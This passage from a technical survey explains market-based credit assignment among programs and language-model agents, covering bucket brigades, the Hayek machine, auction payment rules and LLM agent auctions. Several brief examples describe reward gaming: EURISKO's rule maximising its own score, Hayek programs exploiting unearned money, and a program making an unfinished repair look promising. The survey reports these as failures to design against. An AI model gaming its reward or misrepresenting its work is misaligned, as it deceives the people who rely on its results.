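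Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh reported no experiments with the wide market, and they left open how to express standard reinforcement-learning problems in this form. One application they suggest is a group of language models that share a long message, with each model buying the right to read only part of it. If the coder bought only the searcher's note about the cause of the failure, the coder's payment would go to the program that had helped.

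### Prices as gradients

A program in the wide market still has to decide how much to bid for its inputs. If it knows the price of its output, it can work out what each input is worth. Suppose the user pays ten credits for each error fixed, and one more finding from the searcher lets the coder fix 0.5 more errors on average. So a finding is worth five credits to the coder. If another second of processor time gives the searcher 0.2 more findings, that second is worth one credit to the searcher, because 10 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 1.

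This is the chain rule from calculus, which multiplies the effects of successive steps. For a program that turns an input *x* into outputs *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on, the most it should pay for a little more of *x* is

price of *x* = (price of *y*₁ × ∂*y*₁/∂*x*) + (price of *y*₂ × ∂*y*₂/∂*x*) + …

where ∂*y*₁/∂*x* is the extra amount of *y*₁ from one more unit of *x*. The user's payment for the final result sets the last price, and the others follow from it, one step at a time.

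Backpropagation, the standard method of training neural networks, uses the same recursion. It starts with the network's final score and works back through the layers, calculating how much a small change in each internal value would alter the score. Each internal value corresponds to a good, and its effect on the score corresponds to that good's price.

Suppose a planner chose all the quantities to give the user the greatest benefit, without using more of any good than exists. A good's shadow price is the amount this benefit would rise if there were one more unit of the good. Shadow prices follow the recursion above. If the programs form a simple chain, each can improve the whole system by looking only at its own profit. A small change to the coder's settings changes its revenue by the price of its output times the change in that output, and changes the user's benefit by the same amount. So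 if every program adjusts its settings to increase its profit at these prices, the adjustments are exactly the same as in backpropagation.

A second of processor time can go to only one program, whereas a value inside a neural network can feed every unit in the next layer at once, and its effects add up. When several programs compete for processor time, the market must therefore also allocate it among them. The best division of a good gives every program that uses it the same benefit from its last unit. If another second is worth three credits to the coder and one to the tester, some time should move from the tester to the coder.

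The argument shows what the right prices would be, but a market still has to find them. It also assumes that outputs change smoothly with inputs and that the programs don't form loops. Neither assumption holds for the repair job, since a slightly longer search may find either the cause or nothing, and the tester sends faulty changes back to the coder. A language model could estimate the value of more tokens by comparing many repairs done with smaller and larger budgets. But those trials would use tokens too, and the estimates might not apply to the next repair.

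## Passing a payment back along a chain of programs

Programs can calculate prices backwards from the user's payment, but only if each program knows how its output responds to each input. A simpler method, the bucket brigade, passes money back along the chain one sale at a time. Each program that acts pays its bid to the program that acted before it, and the user pays whichever program acts last. The method is named after the lines of people who passed buckets of water by hand to a fire.

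### Three programs and one payment

Suppose the planner (A), the searcher (B) and the coder (C) act in turn on the missing sales report. A wins its turn with a bid of 10 credits, B with 25 and C with 60. No program acts before A, so its bid goes to the house, the system's own account. As before, the user pays 100 credits only if the repair works.

| | Pays | Receives | Gain if the repair works | Gain if it fails |
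|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (planner) | 10 to the house | 25 from B | 15 | 15 |
| B (searcher) | 25 to A | 60 from C | 35 | 35 |
| C (coder) | 60 to B | 100 or 0 from the user | 40 | −60 |
| House | nothing | 10 from A | 10 | 10 |

If the repair works, the gains add up to the user's 100 credits. C's profit is large because C paid only 60 for a task that would earn 100. A rival coder of equal skill could bid 61, and competition would raise the price, though how close it gets to 100 depends on the auction rule.

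If the repair fails, the gains add up to zero, and C bears the whole loss. A and B keep their profits even if A caused the failure by sending the searcher to the wrong server.

The earlier programs in the chain bear the loss later, when the programs after them lower their bids. If the job keeps failing, and after each attempt every program moves its bid halfway towards the amount it has just received, the bids fall one program at a time, starting with the last.

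| Attempt | Bids of A, B and C | A's gain | B's gain | C's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10, 25, 60 | 15 | 35 | −60 |
| 2 | 17.5, 42.5, 30 | 25 | −12.5 | −30 |
| 3 | 30, 36.3, 15 | 6.3 | −21.3 | −15 |
| 4 | 33.1, 25.6, 7.5 | −7.5 | −18.1 | −7.5 |

B first loses money on the second attempt and A on the fourth. Until then A raises its bid, because it is still responding to the high prices that B paid. After four failures A is about 39 credits ahead and C has lost 112.5.

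The delay is this long because C bids the same amount for good and bad work. If C could recognise a poor diagnosis, it might bid five credits for it instead of 60, and B would lose 20 on the first attempt. But C would have to use computing power to read the searcher's notes before bidding.

### Holland's rules and long chains

Holland (1985), in *Properties of the Bucket Brigade Algorithm*, designed the payments for classifier systems, in which many simple if-then rules work by posting messages to one another. Each rule has a strength, which serves both as its money and as a measure of its usefulness. When the posted messages match a rule's conditions, it bids

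bid = *c* × specificity × strength

where *c* is a small constant such as 1/8, and specificity counts how many details the rule's conditions require. The highest bidders post their own messages. Each pays its bid in equal shares to the rules whose messages it responded to. When the environment pays a reward, all the rules active at that moment share it equally.

Specific rules bid more because they are more likely to be relevant, which also protects general rules from paying for a turn when they would do the wrong thing. The assistant might have one rule that restarts the mail server whenever a report is missing, and another that clears the disk if a report is missing and the disk is full. When the disk is full, the second rule outbids the first, so the assistant clears the disk instead of restarting the server.

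Holland stressed that the system needs no record of which rule did what, because each rule deals only with its neighbours. A rule that sends a convincing message without doing the work also tends to lose money. The next rule checks the environment as well as the message, so it often doesn't bid, and the first rule earns nothing from the turn it paid for.

This method is slow because credit moves back only one step each time the whole sequence runs. Suppose every rule bids a tenth of its strength, starts with a strength of 100, and belongs to a chain that always earns 100 credits. Only the last rule gains on the first run, the rule before it also gains on the second, and so on. A rule's strength stops changing when its bid equals its income, so every rule eventually bids 100. The last rule's bid passes 90 after 21 runs, the one before it after 37, and the third from the end after 51. In a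 chain of ten rules, the first rule's bid takes nearly 140 runs to pass 90. These figures assume that every run succeeds and the same rules always win, so real learning would be slower.

Holland's remedy was a rule that stays active for the whole job. In his example of a plan for going home, the detailed steps vary with where the car is and what errands there are, but a general "going home" rule is active from the start until the reward arrives. The reward strengthens this rule, so on the next run it pays more to the rule that started the plan, however many steps lie between that first rule and the reward. But a useless rule could also gain strength simply by being active when the reward arrives.

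Another remedy is to keep the chains short. Wilson (1987), in *Hierarchical Credit Allocation in a Classifier System*, suggested arranging behaviour in levels, so that a long sequence of actions consists of a few modules, each with a short chain inside it. A job of 100 steps could become ten modules of ten steps, and credit would pass through at most ten payments at each level. *Credit Assignment in Rule Discovery Systems Based on Genetic Algorithms* describes RUDI, which assigned credit at two levels, and reports experiments in which this improved learning.

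No one had proved that the bucket brigade must work. The closest result was Richard Sutton's 1988 proof for temporal-difference learning, a method that repeatedly moves each estimate of value towards the estimate that follows it. The bidding programs adjust their prices in much the same way, but as *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out, Sutton's proof doesn't cover competition between programs. *Economy of Minds* derives a similar result for language models. If the next winner's payment equals, on average, the discounted value of the state it buys, then the payments follow the standard equation for values in reinforcement learning. This explains what correct prices would achieve, but it assumes the hard part, that buyers already price states correctly.

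### Separating bids from wealth and conserving money

Holland uses strength as both a rule's money and the basis for its bid, so a rule that bids a tenth of its strength must save 1,000 credits before it can offer 100, and a rich rule bids high even where it is of little use. Jürgen Schmidhuber's 1987 designs, called PSALMs (prototypical self-referential associating learning mechanisms), let programs set their own bids. A program with 1,000 credits can then offer 5 for a poor state and 60 for a good one.

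The PSALMs also introduced credit conservation, which means that money enters only as outside reward and leaves only through consumption. Kwee, Hutter and Schmidhuber wrote in *Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds* that Holland's economy had no such law and could create money out of nothing. The payments in Holland's paper do balance, since the sellers receive what the buyer pays, but new money can enter when a rule that replaces a bankrupt one starts with a fresh endowment.

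This can keep useless programs running. Suppose every newcomer starts with 50 newly created credits, and A has learned to make an unfinished repair look promising. A newcomer buys the repair for 50, earns nothing and goes bankrupt. Then another newcomer arrives with 50 more. A can keep running on these sales for as long as newcomers arrive, even though the user never pays.

*A Local Learning Algorithm for Dynamic Feedforward and Recurrent Networks* (Schmidhuber, 1989) applies conservation to a neural network, with the weights of the connections between units acting as money. Whenever a unit becomes active, its connections pass part of their weight to the connections that helped activate the unit before it. The total weight changes only when reward adds some or when some is lost through the input units, much as A's bid goes to the house.

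He tested it on XOR, a small standard problem in which the network must answer yes if exactly one of two inputs is on. Over 20 runs, the network needed an average of 619 examples to find a solution, but a little more training could spoil most of these solutions. In ten further runs, it needed about 674 presentations of each of the four patterns to reach a solution that lasted. So conserving money did not make learning fast or stable, even with very short chains.

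### Baum's two principles

Eric Baum argued that an internal market must conserve money and, like agoric systems, enforce property rights. In his Hayek machine, named after the economist Friedrich Hayek, each auction sells the whole problem to one program. Only that program can then act on the problem, collect a reward from it or sell it. It can keep the problem by outbidding everyone else, which costs it nothing because it pays itself.

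The argument for these rules assumes that programs make only profitable trades. Money can't appear from nowhere, so if no one loses, a newcomer can profit only when the payer pays more in total or the programs use less computing power. Suppose a new searcher, D, outbids B, buying the task from A for 26 credits. If D's notes are as useful as B's, C will pay 60 for them and D gains 34. If they are useless, C offers perhaps five and D loses 21. This conclusion about when newcomers can profit is similar to a theorem in economics about when free trade leads to an efficient outcome, according to the abstract of Baum's 1998 essay, which appears in the Emergent Epistemology Salon's *Manifesto for an Evolutionary Economics of Intelligence* (2007).

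However, the argument depends on C detecting that the notes are useless, and the programs begin as random code, which can't do that. Baum's answer was that irrational programs lose money and disappear, leaving the ones that trade sensibly. He offered this as a conjecture, so the support for it comes from experiments.

A program that can assign itself value doesn't need to be useful to get processor time. *Comparative Ecology* (Miller and Drexler, 1988) gives an example from EURISKO, Douglas Lenat's program of the early 1980s, which invented and judged its own rules of thumb. Rules with a higher "interestingness" score got more processor time. One rule reached the maximum score by listing itself as a creator of whatever other rules the system found interesting. Forbidding direct self-reward wouldn't be enough, because two rules could reward each other. If money were conserved, two such rules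 would run out of money, just as the three abandoned programs do when they have to pay rent.

Programs can steal from each other when property rights are weak. Kwee and colleagues noted that programs in one of the PSALMs could take others' money and use it in ways that didn't help the system. Miller and Drexler thought the protection in agoric systems could prevent such theft more reliably than any police force.

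Unclear ownership also creates a tragedy of the commons, in which each user of a shared resource gains by overusing it while the others bear most of the harm. In Holland's system, the shared resource is the reward. Suppose two rules are active when 100 credits arrive, so each gets 50. If a third rule also becomes active and interferes, cutting the reward to 90, each rule receives 30. The third rule gains 30 credits (less its bid), the other two lose 20 each, and the payer gets a worse result. Selling the problem to a single owner prevents this because only the owner receives the reward.

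Under single ownership, a program that overvalues the task can keep outbidding everyone for free and stall the work. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh suggest charging the owner a small fraction of its wealth at every step. At 1 per cent, an owner with 200 credits would pay two credits for the first step, and would eventually have to sell or go broke.

### What the Hayek machine learned

Baum and Durdanovic (2000), in *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy*, tested the third version of the Hayek machine on a late-1990s PC, starting with programs made of random code. In each auction, every program tries out its actions on a copy of the problem and estimates the value of the state it would reach. It bids that estimate or its whole wealth, whichever is smaller. The highest bidder pays the previous winner and acts. Programs also pay a tiny tax on each instruction, unprofitable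 ones disappear, and wealthy ones create altered copies of themselves.

The main test was Blocks World. One stack of coloured blocks serves as a model, and the machine must copy it by moving blocks one at a time among three other stacks. It receives a reward only if it finishes the copy and signals that it is done. Training began with a single block, and the problems got larger as the machine improved.

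The authors gave some runs a function called NumCorrect, which counts how many blocks at the bottom of the copy match the model. The results depended heavily on it:

| Method | With NumCorrect | Without NumCorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Hayek, three colours | almost 90% of 200-block problems in the best run | about 50 blocks |
| Hayek, 10 or 20 colours | up to 50 blocks consistently | not reported |
| Neural network with temporal-difference learning | about 8 blocks | 4 blocks |

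The 200-block run took about a week, after which the machine could solve a new problem in a few seconds. Another version lacked NumCorrect but had an instruction that chose at random between two pieces of code. Its programs discovered the exact NumCorrect function for themselves, but computing it took hundreds of instructions, and after a week the machine consistently solved only 20-block problems.

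Baum and Durdanovic ran the eight-block comparison of learning methods themselves. The neural network was seriously handicapped because it saw only the top five blocks of each stack, although an outside signal told it when the copy was complete. Genetic programming, which breeds and mutates whole programs, solved 70 per cent of three-block problems and 30 per cent of four-block ones. Planning software, which searches for a solution to one given problem, had solved a 100-block problem in 11 minutes. But the planner already knew the goal, and all its blocks started on the table, which makes the task much easier.

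The trained machine contained a thousand or more programs of three kinds. Cleaners removed wrong blocks, stackers added right ones, and closers declared the job done. Hundreds of them acted in sequence before any reward arrived, whereas classifier systems rarely kept chains of more than a few rules stable. The longer chains probably held because the programs' bids rose with the number of correct blocks. A stacker could therefore bid sensibly on a problem bigger than any it had seen, and the program before it got credit at once. NumCorrect helped with the payments as well as the stacking, because it let every buyer judge what it was bidding on.

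Baum and Durdanovic also broke their own rules on purpose. When they chose the winner by a lottery weighted by bids, the machine never solved more than six blocks, even with NumCorrect. A lottery can work well for sharing processor time, but here it forces the owner to sell too cheaply. If B bids 25 credits and a useless program bids five, the useless program wins one time in six, and A then receives only five credits. When money could enter without a solved problem, sometimes because of a bug, the programs quickly learned to exploit this and stopped cooperating. When the tax was too high, money drained away and the programs became almost random.

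The machine learned to solve about half of a fully scrambled Rubik's cube, typically the whole first layer and two pieces of the next. It received rewards for partial progress, and the researchers tried several versions of the reward and of the functions available to the programs. In another set-up, which began with cubes one turn away from solved, it unscrambled 80 per cent of cubes mixed with 20 quarter-turns and 40 per cent of those mixed with 30. In every version it stopped improving after a few days, because each further step needed a longer piece of code. Random changes were unlikely to produce that code, and the payments could reward it only once it existed.

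Rush Hour, a puzzle about moving cars out of the way so that one can leave, provides a real chain of payments. For one puzzle worth 13 credits, four programs acted:

| Program | Paid | Received | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1052 | 6.749 | 7.369 | 0.620 |
| A1011 | 7.369 | 9.208 | 1.839 |
| A1006 | 9.208 | 13.741 | 4.533 |
| A1198 | 13.741 | 13.000 | −0.741 |

The last program took two turns and paid itself for the second. It lost money on this puzzle because it bid slightly too much, but it made a profit on others. The first program's 6.749 credits went to the house. Across all its runs, the machine solved 15 of the game's 40 puzzles, and its best run solved nine at once. Genetic programming solved none of the complete puzzles.

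An outside group, Kwee and colleagues, had less success when they reimplemented Hayek4, a later version that uses a different programming language and had reportedly found a general solution to Blocks World. They found it hard to reproduce and wrote that keeping it stable "still seems to remain an art". Their version reached stacks of 30 blocks within 1,000 problems when they put in the five programs of the published solution by hand, but typically stalled at five blocks when it had to find the programs itself. They had simplified the design, for example by using a fixed reward, so this doesn't refute the original result, but it does suggest that the success depended on details beyond the two principles.

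The rebuilt machine solved a small maze in which two places looked identical and it had to remember which side it had started from. After about 1,000 attempts, only eight of its 1,000 or more programs remained, and each bid 100 credits, the exact value of the reward. That value had passed back through the whole chain, as expected with the bucket brigade, but the chain was only about six steps long.

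## Which auction rules make self-interested bids serve the whole task

Selection had pushed the bids in the rebuilt Hayek machine up to the full value of the reward, which left its programs no profit. A program that learns to choose its own bids has a reason to bid less, because it keeps whatever it doesn't pay. Low bids can leave earlier programs short of money or let a worse program win the turn. Whether programs seeking profit still find the best sequence of steps depends largely on the auction rule, which sets what the buyer pays and what the seller receives.

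### Honest bids and exact clones

*Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* gives conditions under which it does. Every action the system can take belongs to a program, and the programs bid for the turn in each state. The winner's gain is

gain = reward + *γ* × highest bid for the next state − second-highest bid for this state

and the losers gain nothing. The discount factor *γ* makes later money count for a little less, and the examples below leave it out.

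As in Drexler and Miller's processor auction, the winner pays the second-highest bid, so a program has no reason to bid anything but what the turn is worth to it. Suppose the coder expects to earn 60 credits from a turn. If a rival bids 50, the coder pays 50 whether it bids 55 or 60. If the rival bids 57, bidding 55 forfeits a gain of 3 credits. If the rival bids 65, bidding 70 wins the turn at a loss of 5 credits.

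When bids are honest, each program bidding on the last step bids the payment it expects from the user if it acts. The highest of these bids is the value of the state when the best program finishes the job. A program one step earlier sells at that price, so its own honest bid includes the value of the best possible finish. By the same argument at each earlier step, every program bids the average reward from its action followed by the best choices afterwards, which reinforcement-learning researchers call the action's Q-value. The highest bidder in each state is therefore the program with the best action, and the auctions produce the best sequence of actions without any program knowing the whole plan.

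The proof describes an equilibrium, a set of bids that no program has a reason to change. It does not guarantee that learning programs will reach it. If the coder starts by undervaluing diagnosed faults, the searcher earns little and rarely wins a turn. The coder then sees few diagnosed faults and has little chance to correct its mistake.

The result also assumes that each program considers only its current transaction. Under this rule, the seller receives the highest bid, the buyer pays the second-highest, and the system covers any difference. A searcher that planned ahead could bid 200 credits for the task it had just finished. If the coder bid 60, the searcher would pay 60 as buyer and receive 200 as seller, gaining 140 without doing any more work. A searcher that considers each purchase separately ignores what it receives as seller, so it has no reason to bid this way.

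The other assumption is that every program has an exact clone. The two highest bids are then equal, so the buyer pays the full value of the state. The seller receives the same amount, with nothing added from the system's account.

*Modularity in Reinforcement Learning via Algorithmic Independence in Credit Assignment* (Chang, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021) keeps the overhead of clones low by letting each program bid twice. This works only if training treats the second bid as a rival's, because a program that could lower both bids together would pay less for every turn it won.

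The experiments with cloned programs were small. In a grid world, three programs each had one skill: opening a red door, reaching a green goal or reaching a blue one. After training on the green goal, they learned to reach the blue one much more efficiently than a conventional learner that chose among the same three skills. In another test, each program applied one geometric transformation to a distorted image of a handwritten digit. The only reward came when a classifier recognised the digit, and the programs learned to undo the distortions.

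Chang and colleagues studied why such markets adapt well. In their simplest test, the best sequence of actions was A, B, C, and the new task changed only the last step. They compared the market with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard method that trains a single policy to choose among all the actions. Both learned the original task about equally fast, but the market adapted to the new one 13.9 times as efficiently.

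Their explanation is that each program learns only from its own purchases and sales. When the last step starts to fail, the programs that compete for that step get the negative feedback, and the others have less reason to change. PPO mixes the feedback on different steps, so learning the new last step can disturb the earlier ones. Chang and colleagues proved that certain methods that learn values one step at a time keep the feedback separate, and that methods like PPO never do. Their proof covers only sequences without loops, so it doesn't apply to the repair job, which loops between the coder and the tester.

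### Three payment rules

Exact clones are a strong requirement. Suppose instead that the searcher has found the cause of the failure and two different coders want the task, one valuing it at 60 credits and the other at 50. *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* and the later work on language models consider three rules. The second-price rule is the one above, with the system's account making up the difference. Under the credit-conserving Vickrey rule, the buyer pays the second-highest bid to the seller. Under the first-price rule, which is the bucket brigade, the buyer pays its full bid to the seller.

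| Values of the bidders | Rule | Buyer pays | Seller receives | System adds | Buyer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 and 50 | Second-price | 50 | 60 | 10 | 10 |
| 60 and 50 | Credit-conserving | 50 | 50 | 0 | 10 |
| 60 and 50 | First-price | about 51 | about 51 | 0 | about 9 |
| 60 and 60 (clones) | Any of the three | 60 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| 60 alone | Second-price | 0 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 60 alone | Credit-conserving | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
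| 60 alone | First-price | almost 0 | almost 0 | 0 | almost 60 |

Under the second-price rule, the seller's payment always reflects what its work was worth, but new money must cover any gap between the two top bids. With a single bidder, the whole payment is new money. Unearned money ended cooperation in the Hayek machine, so a continuing subsidy is a risk even when one person owns everything and can afford it.

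The other two rules conserve credit but underpay the seller, which can change the step the market chooses. Say the planner could skip the search and rewrite the request instead, at the same cost, producing a task that two coders each value at 55. Searching is better because it leads to a state worth 60. But the credit-conserving rule pays 50 for the searched task and 55 for the rewritten one, so the market chooses the rewrite. The first-price rule leads to the same wrong choice, with payments of about 51 and 55.

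Under the first-price rule, the better coder gains nothing if it bids 60. To make a profit, it has to bid less than its true valuation, which is called bid shading. The 51 in the table assumes that it knows its rival's value. Usually it must guess, and if it bids 45 while its rival bids 48, the worse coder gets the task and the system loses 10 credits of value.

If two bidders in a first-price auction have values equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 100, and neither knows the other's, each does best by bidding half its value. With five such bidders, each does best by bidding four-fifths of its value. The bidder with the highest value still wins, because all of them bid the same fraction of their value. The average payment is also the same as under the second-price rule, about 33 credits with two bidders, so in an evenly matched market the seller earns no more on average from first-price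 bids than from the credit-conserving rule.

### How much bid shading can cost

Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets*, compared the winner's value with the best bidder's value to calculate how much a first-price auction can lose when it gives a single request to the wrong bidder. Earlier theory guarantees that the auction achieves at least 1 − 1/*e* of the best possible value, or about 63 per cent. If the bidders' values are independent, the guarantee rises to about 86 per cent.

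Close competition improves it further. If at least two bidders always value the request at a fraction *α* of the average best value or more, the auction achieves at least

1 − 1/*e* + *α*/*e*

of the best possible value. With *α* at one half, this is 82 per cent. Competition that sometimes fails is worth less. Suppose several models reach 90 per cent of the average best value at least 90 per cent of the time. If there are only two such models, the guarantee stays at about 63 per cent. It rises to 74 per cent with four and 84 per cent with 16.

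These are worst cases, and the losses in simulations were much smaller. Trivedi and colleagues ran auctions among 110 language models for more than 30,000 requests in mathematics, coding, question answering and reasoning. A model's value for a request was its estimated chance of a correct answer minus a penalty based on its size. Its bid could depend on its own value and the type of request, but not on its rivals' values. The auction achieved 99.2 per cent of the best possible value, and 98.8 per cent when the researchers steered the models towards bids that were bad for the system but nearly as profitable for the bidders. Sending each type of request to the model with the best average performance on that type achieved 89.4 per cent. The auction did better because a specialist could outbid that model on the requests where it was weak. But the simulation supplied each model's estimate of its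 value, so it measured only the loss from shading.

When four similar models competed, they lost only 0.4 per cent of the possible value, and the winners bid about 12 per cent below their values. When one strong model competed with three weaker specialists, winners bid 29 per cent below their values and the loss rose to 5.1 per cent. Replacing one specialist with a second strong model reduced the loss to 0.8 per cent.

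A platform can create some of this competition by entering its own model and bidding exactly what the request is worth to that model. If that value averages 80 per cent of the best, the guarantee becomes about 93 per cent. The owner of an internal market could do something similar by keeping one plain, dependable program for each kind of step. If a plain coder bid the 50 credits the task was worth to it, the better coder could no longer buy the task for almost nothing.

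These results concern single auctions, where shading is harmless if all the bidders do it equally. In a chain of sales, shading also reduces what the earlier programs earn. Suppose a finished task is worth 100 credits, and each program that bought it along the way bid 12.3 per cent below its value, the average for the four similar models. In the fifth sale from the end, the price is 52 credits. With shading of 29.1 per cent it is 18, so a first step that costs 30 credits of computing would look unprofitable, although it leads to a result worth 100.

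### Language models that learn to shade their bids

*Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions*, a Google DeepMind study from October 2026, tested such chains. Its agents also have to pay for computing, so an agent's profit from a turn is

profit = price received for the new state − price paid for the old state − inference cost

where the inference cost is the price of the tokens it uses. The agent that finishes the task receives the user's reward in place of a sale price. If the searcher buys the task for 40 credits, uses tokens worth five and sells it for 51, its profit is six.

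The DeepMind team rejected exact clones for two reasons. An agent with a clone expects no profit, so it has no reason to take the risk of joining the market. And no firm would copy its own product to compete with itself. Both arguments assume that the agents have separate owners. In an internal market, one person can clone every program, which adds an extra bid for each. Programs with no expected profit would still be fragile, because a run of failed repairs could use up their savings, and they would have no profit margin to rebuild those savings.

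The team used similar agents that differ in cost and reliability instead of clones. One may run on a smaller, cheaper model. Another may have better instructions or access to different documents, so later agents pay more for its work. Because the agents differ, the best one can bid below its true valuation and still win.

Each agent learns to estimate what a state is worth to it, using the prices it later receives minus its costs. It then multiplies this estimate by a shading factor between zero and one. The team compared four ways of choosing the factor:

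- Mirror descent lowers the factor after a win and raises it after a loss. The size of the change depends on how uncertain the agent is about the state's value. With a factor of 0.8 and a step of 0.1, a win lowers it to about 0.72 and a loss raises it to about 0.88.
- Thompson sampling keeps a range of guesses about the lowest factor that would win, weighted by how likely each one is. It draws one guess at random and uses it.
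- The Bayes-optimal method uses the same guesses to maximise the profit margin multiplied by the chance of winning. It prefers a 20 per cent margin with a 60 per cent chance to a 10 per cent margin with an 80 per cent chance.
- PPO tries out different factors and favours those that earned more than the agent's recent average profit.

For the other two auction rules, the team made the agents bid their full estimates, so the study doesn't test whether learning agents would bid honestly under those rules.

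### When only one program can buy

The first experiment was a simulated translation market without language models. Each agent could translate between one pair of languages at a fixed cost, and a text that reached the right language earned a dollar. Translating directly from French to English cost 50 cents, while going through Spanish cost two cents. The goal was for the market to settle on the cheaper route.

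With one agent for each pair of languages, the market failed. Only one agent could buy a Spanish text and translate it into English, so it had no rival. Under the second-price rule, it paid nothing, and the platform had to pay the seller 88 cents. The buyer's bid was reasonable, since it could expect to earn about 85 cents from the text. Under the credit-conserving rule, the seller received nothing. Under the first-price rule, the buyer learned to bid almost nothing.

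The French-to-Spanish agent couldn't cover its costs and went bankrupt, and the failure then spread. Each time an agent dropped out, its competitors had fewer rivals, so they could also buy for almost nothing. Their suppliers then went unpaid, until no route was left. The software assistant has a similar weakness, because it has only one program for each kind of step. If only the tester can use the coder's finished change, the tester can buy it for almost nothing, whatever the user pays at the end.

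Adding rivals whose costs differed by up to 50 per cent from a base figure solved the problem. The market found a three-step route from French to Korean that cost four cents and needed no subsidy. With two agents for each pair of languages, only mirror descent and PPO kept the first-price market stable, but all the methods reached high success rates with four. A Thompson-sampling agent that had estimated the winning factor perfectly would still guess too low half the time and lose the turn. The Bayes-optimal agent tended to bid a little too low, lose, and take the loss as confirmation of its existing belief.

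The team used first-price auctions in its later experiments because the second-price rule could require unlimited subsidies and the credit-conserving rule often left sellers unable to cover their costs. The subsidy problem is the stronger reason, since in an evenly matched market first-price bids pay sellers no more on average than the credit-conserving rule does. The language-model results below don't show how the other two rules would have done.

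### Results with language models

The News Market used research questions about 1,000 corporate and scientific controversies, all invented so that no model could answer from memory. Four kinds of publisher held separate collections of documents, and a sales agent wrote the final answer. Two publishers competed over each collection, one with narrow search queries and one with broad ones. HotpotQA is an existing set of questions that each require facts from two of ten paragraphs. In that test, ten agents could each read one paragraph, and three others competed to write the answer.

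The rival approach was ReAct, in which one language model alternates between reasoning, using a tool and reading the result. All the market's agents used a small model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. ReAct ran once with that model and once with the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro. Costs are in US cents per task and include the cost of the market's assessor, a language model that rates the agents before they bid.

| Method | News Market success | News Market cost | HotpotQA success | HotpotQA cost |
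|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market, mirror descent | 73.4% | 0.102 | 85.0% | 0.344 |
| Market, PPO | 40.0% | 0.053 | 58.0% | 0.292 |
| ReAct, small model | 48.4% | 0.035 | 84.8% | 0.042 |
| ReAct, large model | 78.8% | 1.060 | 91.2% | 1.677 |

In the News Market, the auction system scored 25 percentage points higher than ReAct with the same model, at about three times the cost. It came within about five points of the large model at a tenth of the cost. On HotpotQA, the auction system was no more accurate than ReAct with the same model and cost eight times as much. The agents and the platform made money overall in both domains, so the agents could pay for their own tokens.

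PPO did much worse than mirror descent because it compared each profit with recent ones. Suppose an agent has been earning ten credits a turn and stronger competition cuts this to four. Winning now counts as a worse result than usual, so the agent learns to bid less and begins to lose. Mirror descent avoids this by raising the factor after every loss.

The third domain was Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level mathematics problems. Three generators competed to write a solution, three verifiers to check it and three refiners to improve it. A submitter bid against the verifiers and refiners, and when it won, the current answer became final. Work therefore continued only when a verifier or refiner bid more for another step than the submitter bid to stop. This is a neat way to decide when to stop, which the software assistant must also do.

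| Method | Accuracy | Refinements per problem |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 69.2% | 0 |
| Always one refinement | 70.5% | 1 |
| Always two refinements | 71.8% | 2 |
| Language model decides when to refine | 72.6% | 0.24 |
| Auction, PPO | 74.8% | 0.28 |

The auction's advantage of 2.2 points over the language model that decides when to refine is statistically significant but small. It isn't clear that the market structure produced it, because the auction's value estimates came from training on other Omni-MATH problems, while the language model had a short written prompt and no such training. Counting refinements also leaves out the computation used by the assessor and the verifiers.

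### What the market learned

Training in these experiments adjusted only the bids and left the language models unchanged. In the News Market and HotpotQA, the bidding network was little more than a lookup table. It took the assessor's score for the agent (from 0 to 10) and a marker for ownership, and returned a shading factor and a value that could only rise with the score.

This gives the assessor a large influence on the result. It reads the question and everything found so far, then rates how useful each agent would be next. In the News Market, its instructions are to rate the sales agent 0 or 1 while facts are missing, and to rate the sources that hold those facts 8 or higher. The assessor therefore does much of the work of a central scheduler. On HotpotQA, it accounted for about 94 per cent of the total cost, while the agents cost only 0.019 cents per task. In the News Market, it accounted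 for nearly half of the total.

The bids could still add something that the scores miss. Two publishers with the same documents might deserve similar scores, but narrow queries worked better because they included exact names and the search engine favoured documents that matched them. The publishers with narrow queries therefore earned higher prices. A useful test would give every turn to the agent with the highest score and compare the results with the auction's, but the study compared the News Market and HotpotQA auctions only with ReAct. Training a central scheduler on the same scores and rewards would be another useful comparison.

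Because the models stayed fixed, the market could learn which publisher to use and what to pay, but it couldn't improve the queries each publisher wrote. Any improvement in the work itself would have to come from new or altered programs.

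## How programs enter the market, multiply and go bankrupt

The market in *Economy of Minds* (June 2026) produces new programs while it runs by making altered copies of those that have grown rich, and it removes those that have run out of money. The design follows the Hayek machine but uses prompted language models instead of evolved code.

All the programs share one language model, which never changes, so they differ only in their instructions. Each program has a wake-up condition, a fixed bid and some wealth. Groups so far have had only 10 to 17 programs, according to *Building an Economy of AI Minds* (John, 2026), an article from the Harvard institute behind the research.

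### One task and what follows it

Before each step, every program reads the current state of the task and uses the language model to decide whether it has anything to contribute. Programs that answer yes are eligible, and the eligible program with the highest bid wins the turn. Payments follow the bucket brigade, and the winner keeps any reward that its action brings. If *W* is wealth, *b* is a bid and *r* is the reward, then

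*W*(winner) becomes *W*(winner) − *b*(winner) + *r*

*W*(previous winner) becomes *W*(previous winner) + *b*(winner)

Programs also pay a regular rent, which is the same for all of them whether or not they have acted.

Suppose the planner, the searcher and the coder again bid 10, 25 and 60 credits for their turns, and the user pays 100 for a working repair. Every program starts with 50 credits, and the rent is 5 credits per task. The indexer doesn't wake up, because the repair doesn't need it.

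| Program | Bid | Wealth after a working repair | Wealth after rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 10 | 65 | 60 |
| Searcher | 25 | 85 | 80 |
| Coder | 60 | 90 | 85 |
| Indexer | none | 50 | 45 |

The indexer would run out of money after ten repairs, although its work makes later searches faster. Flat rent removes programs that rarely help along with those that never do. The Hayek machine that Kwee and colleagues rebuilt similarly deleted any program that had been inactive for about 100 problems.

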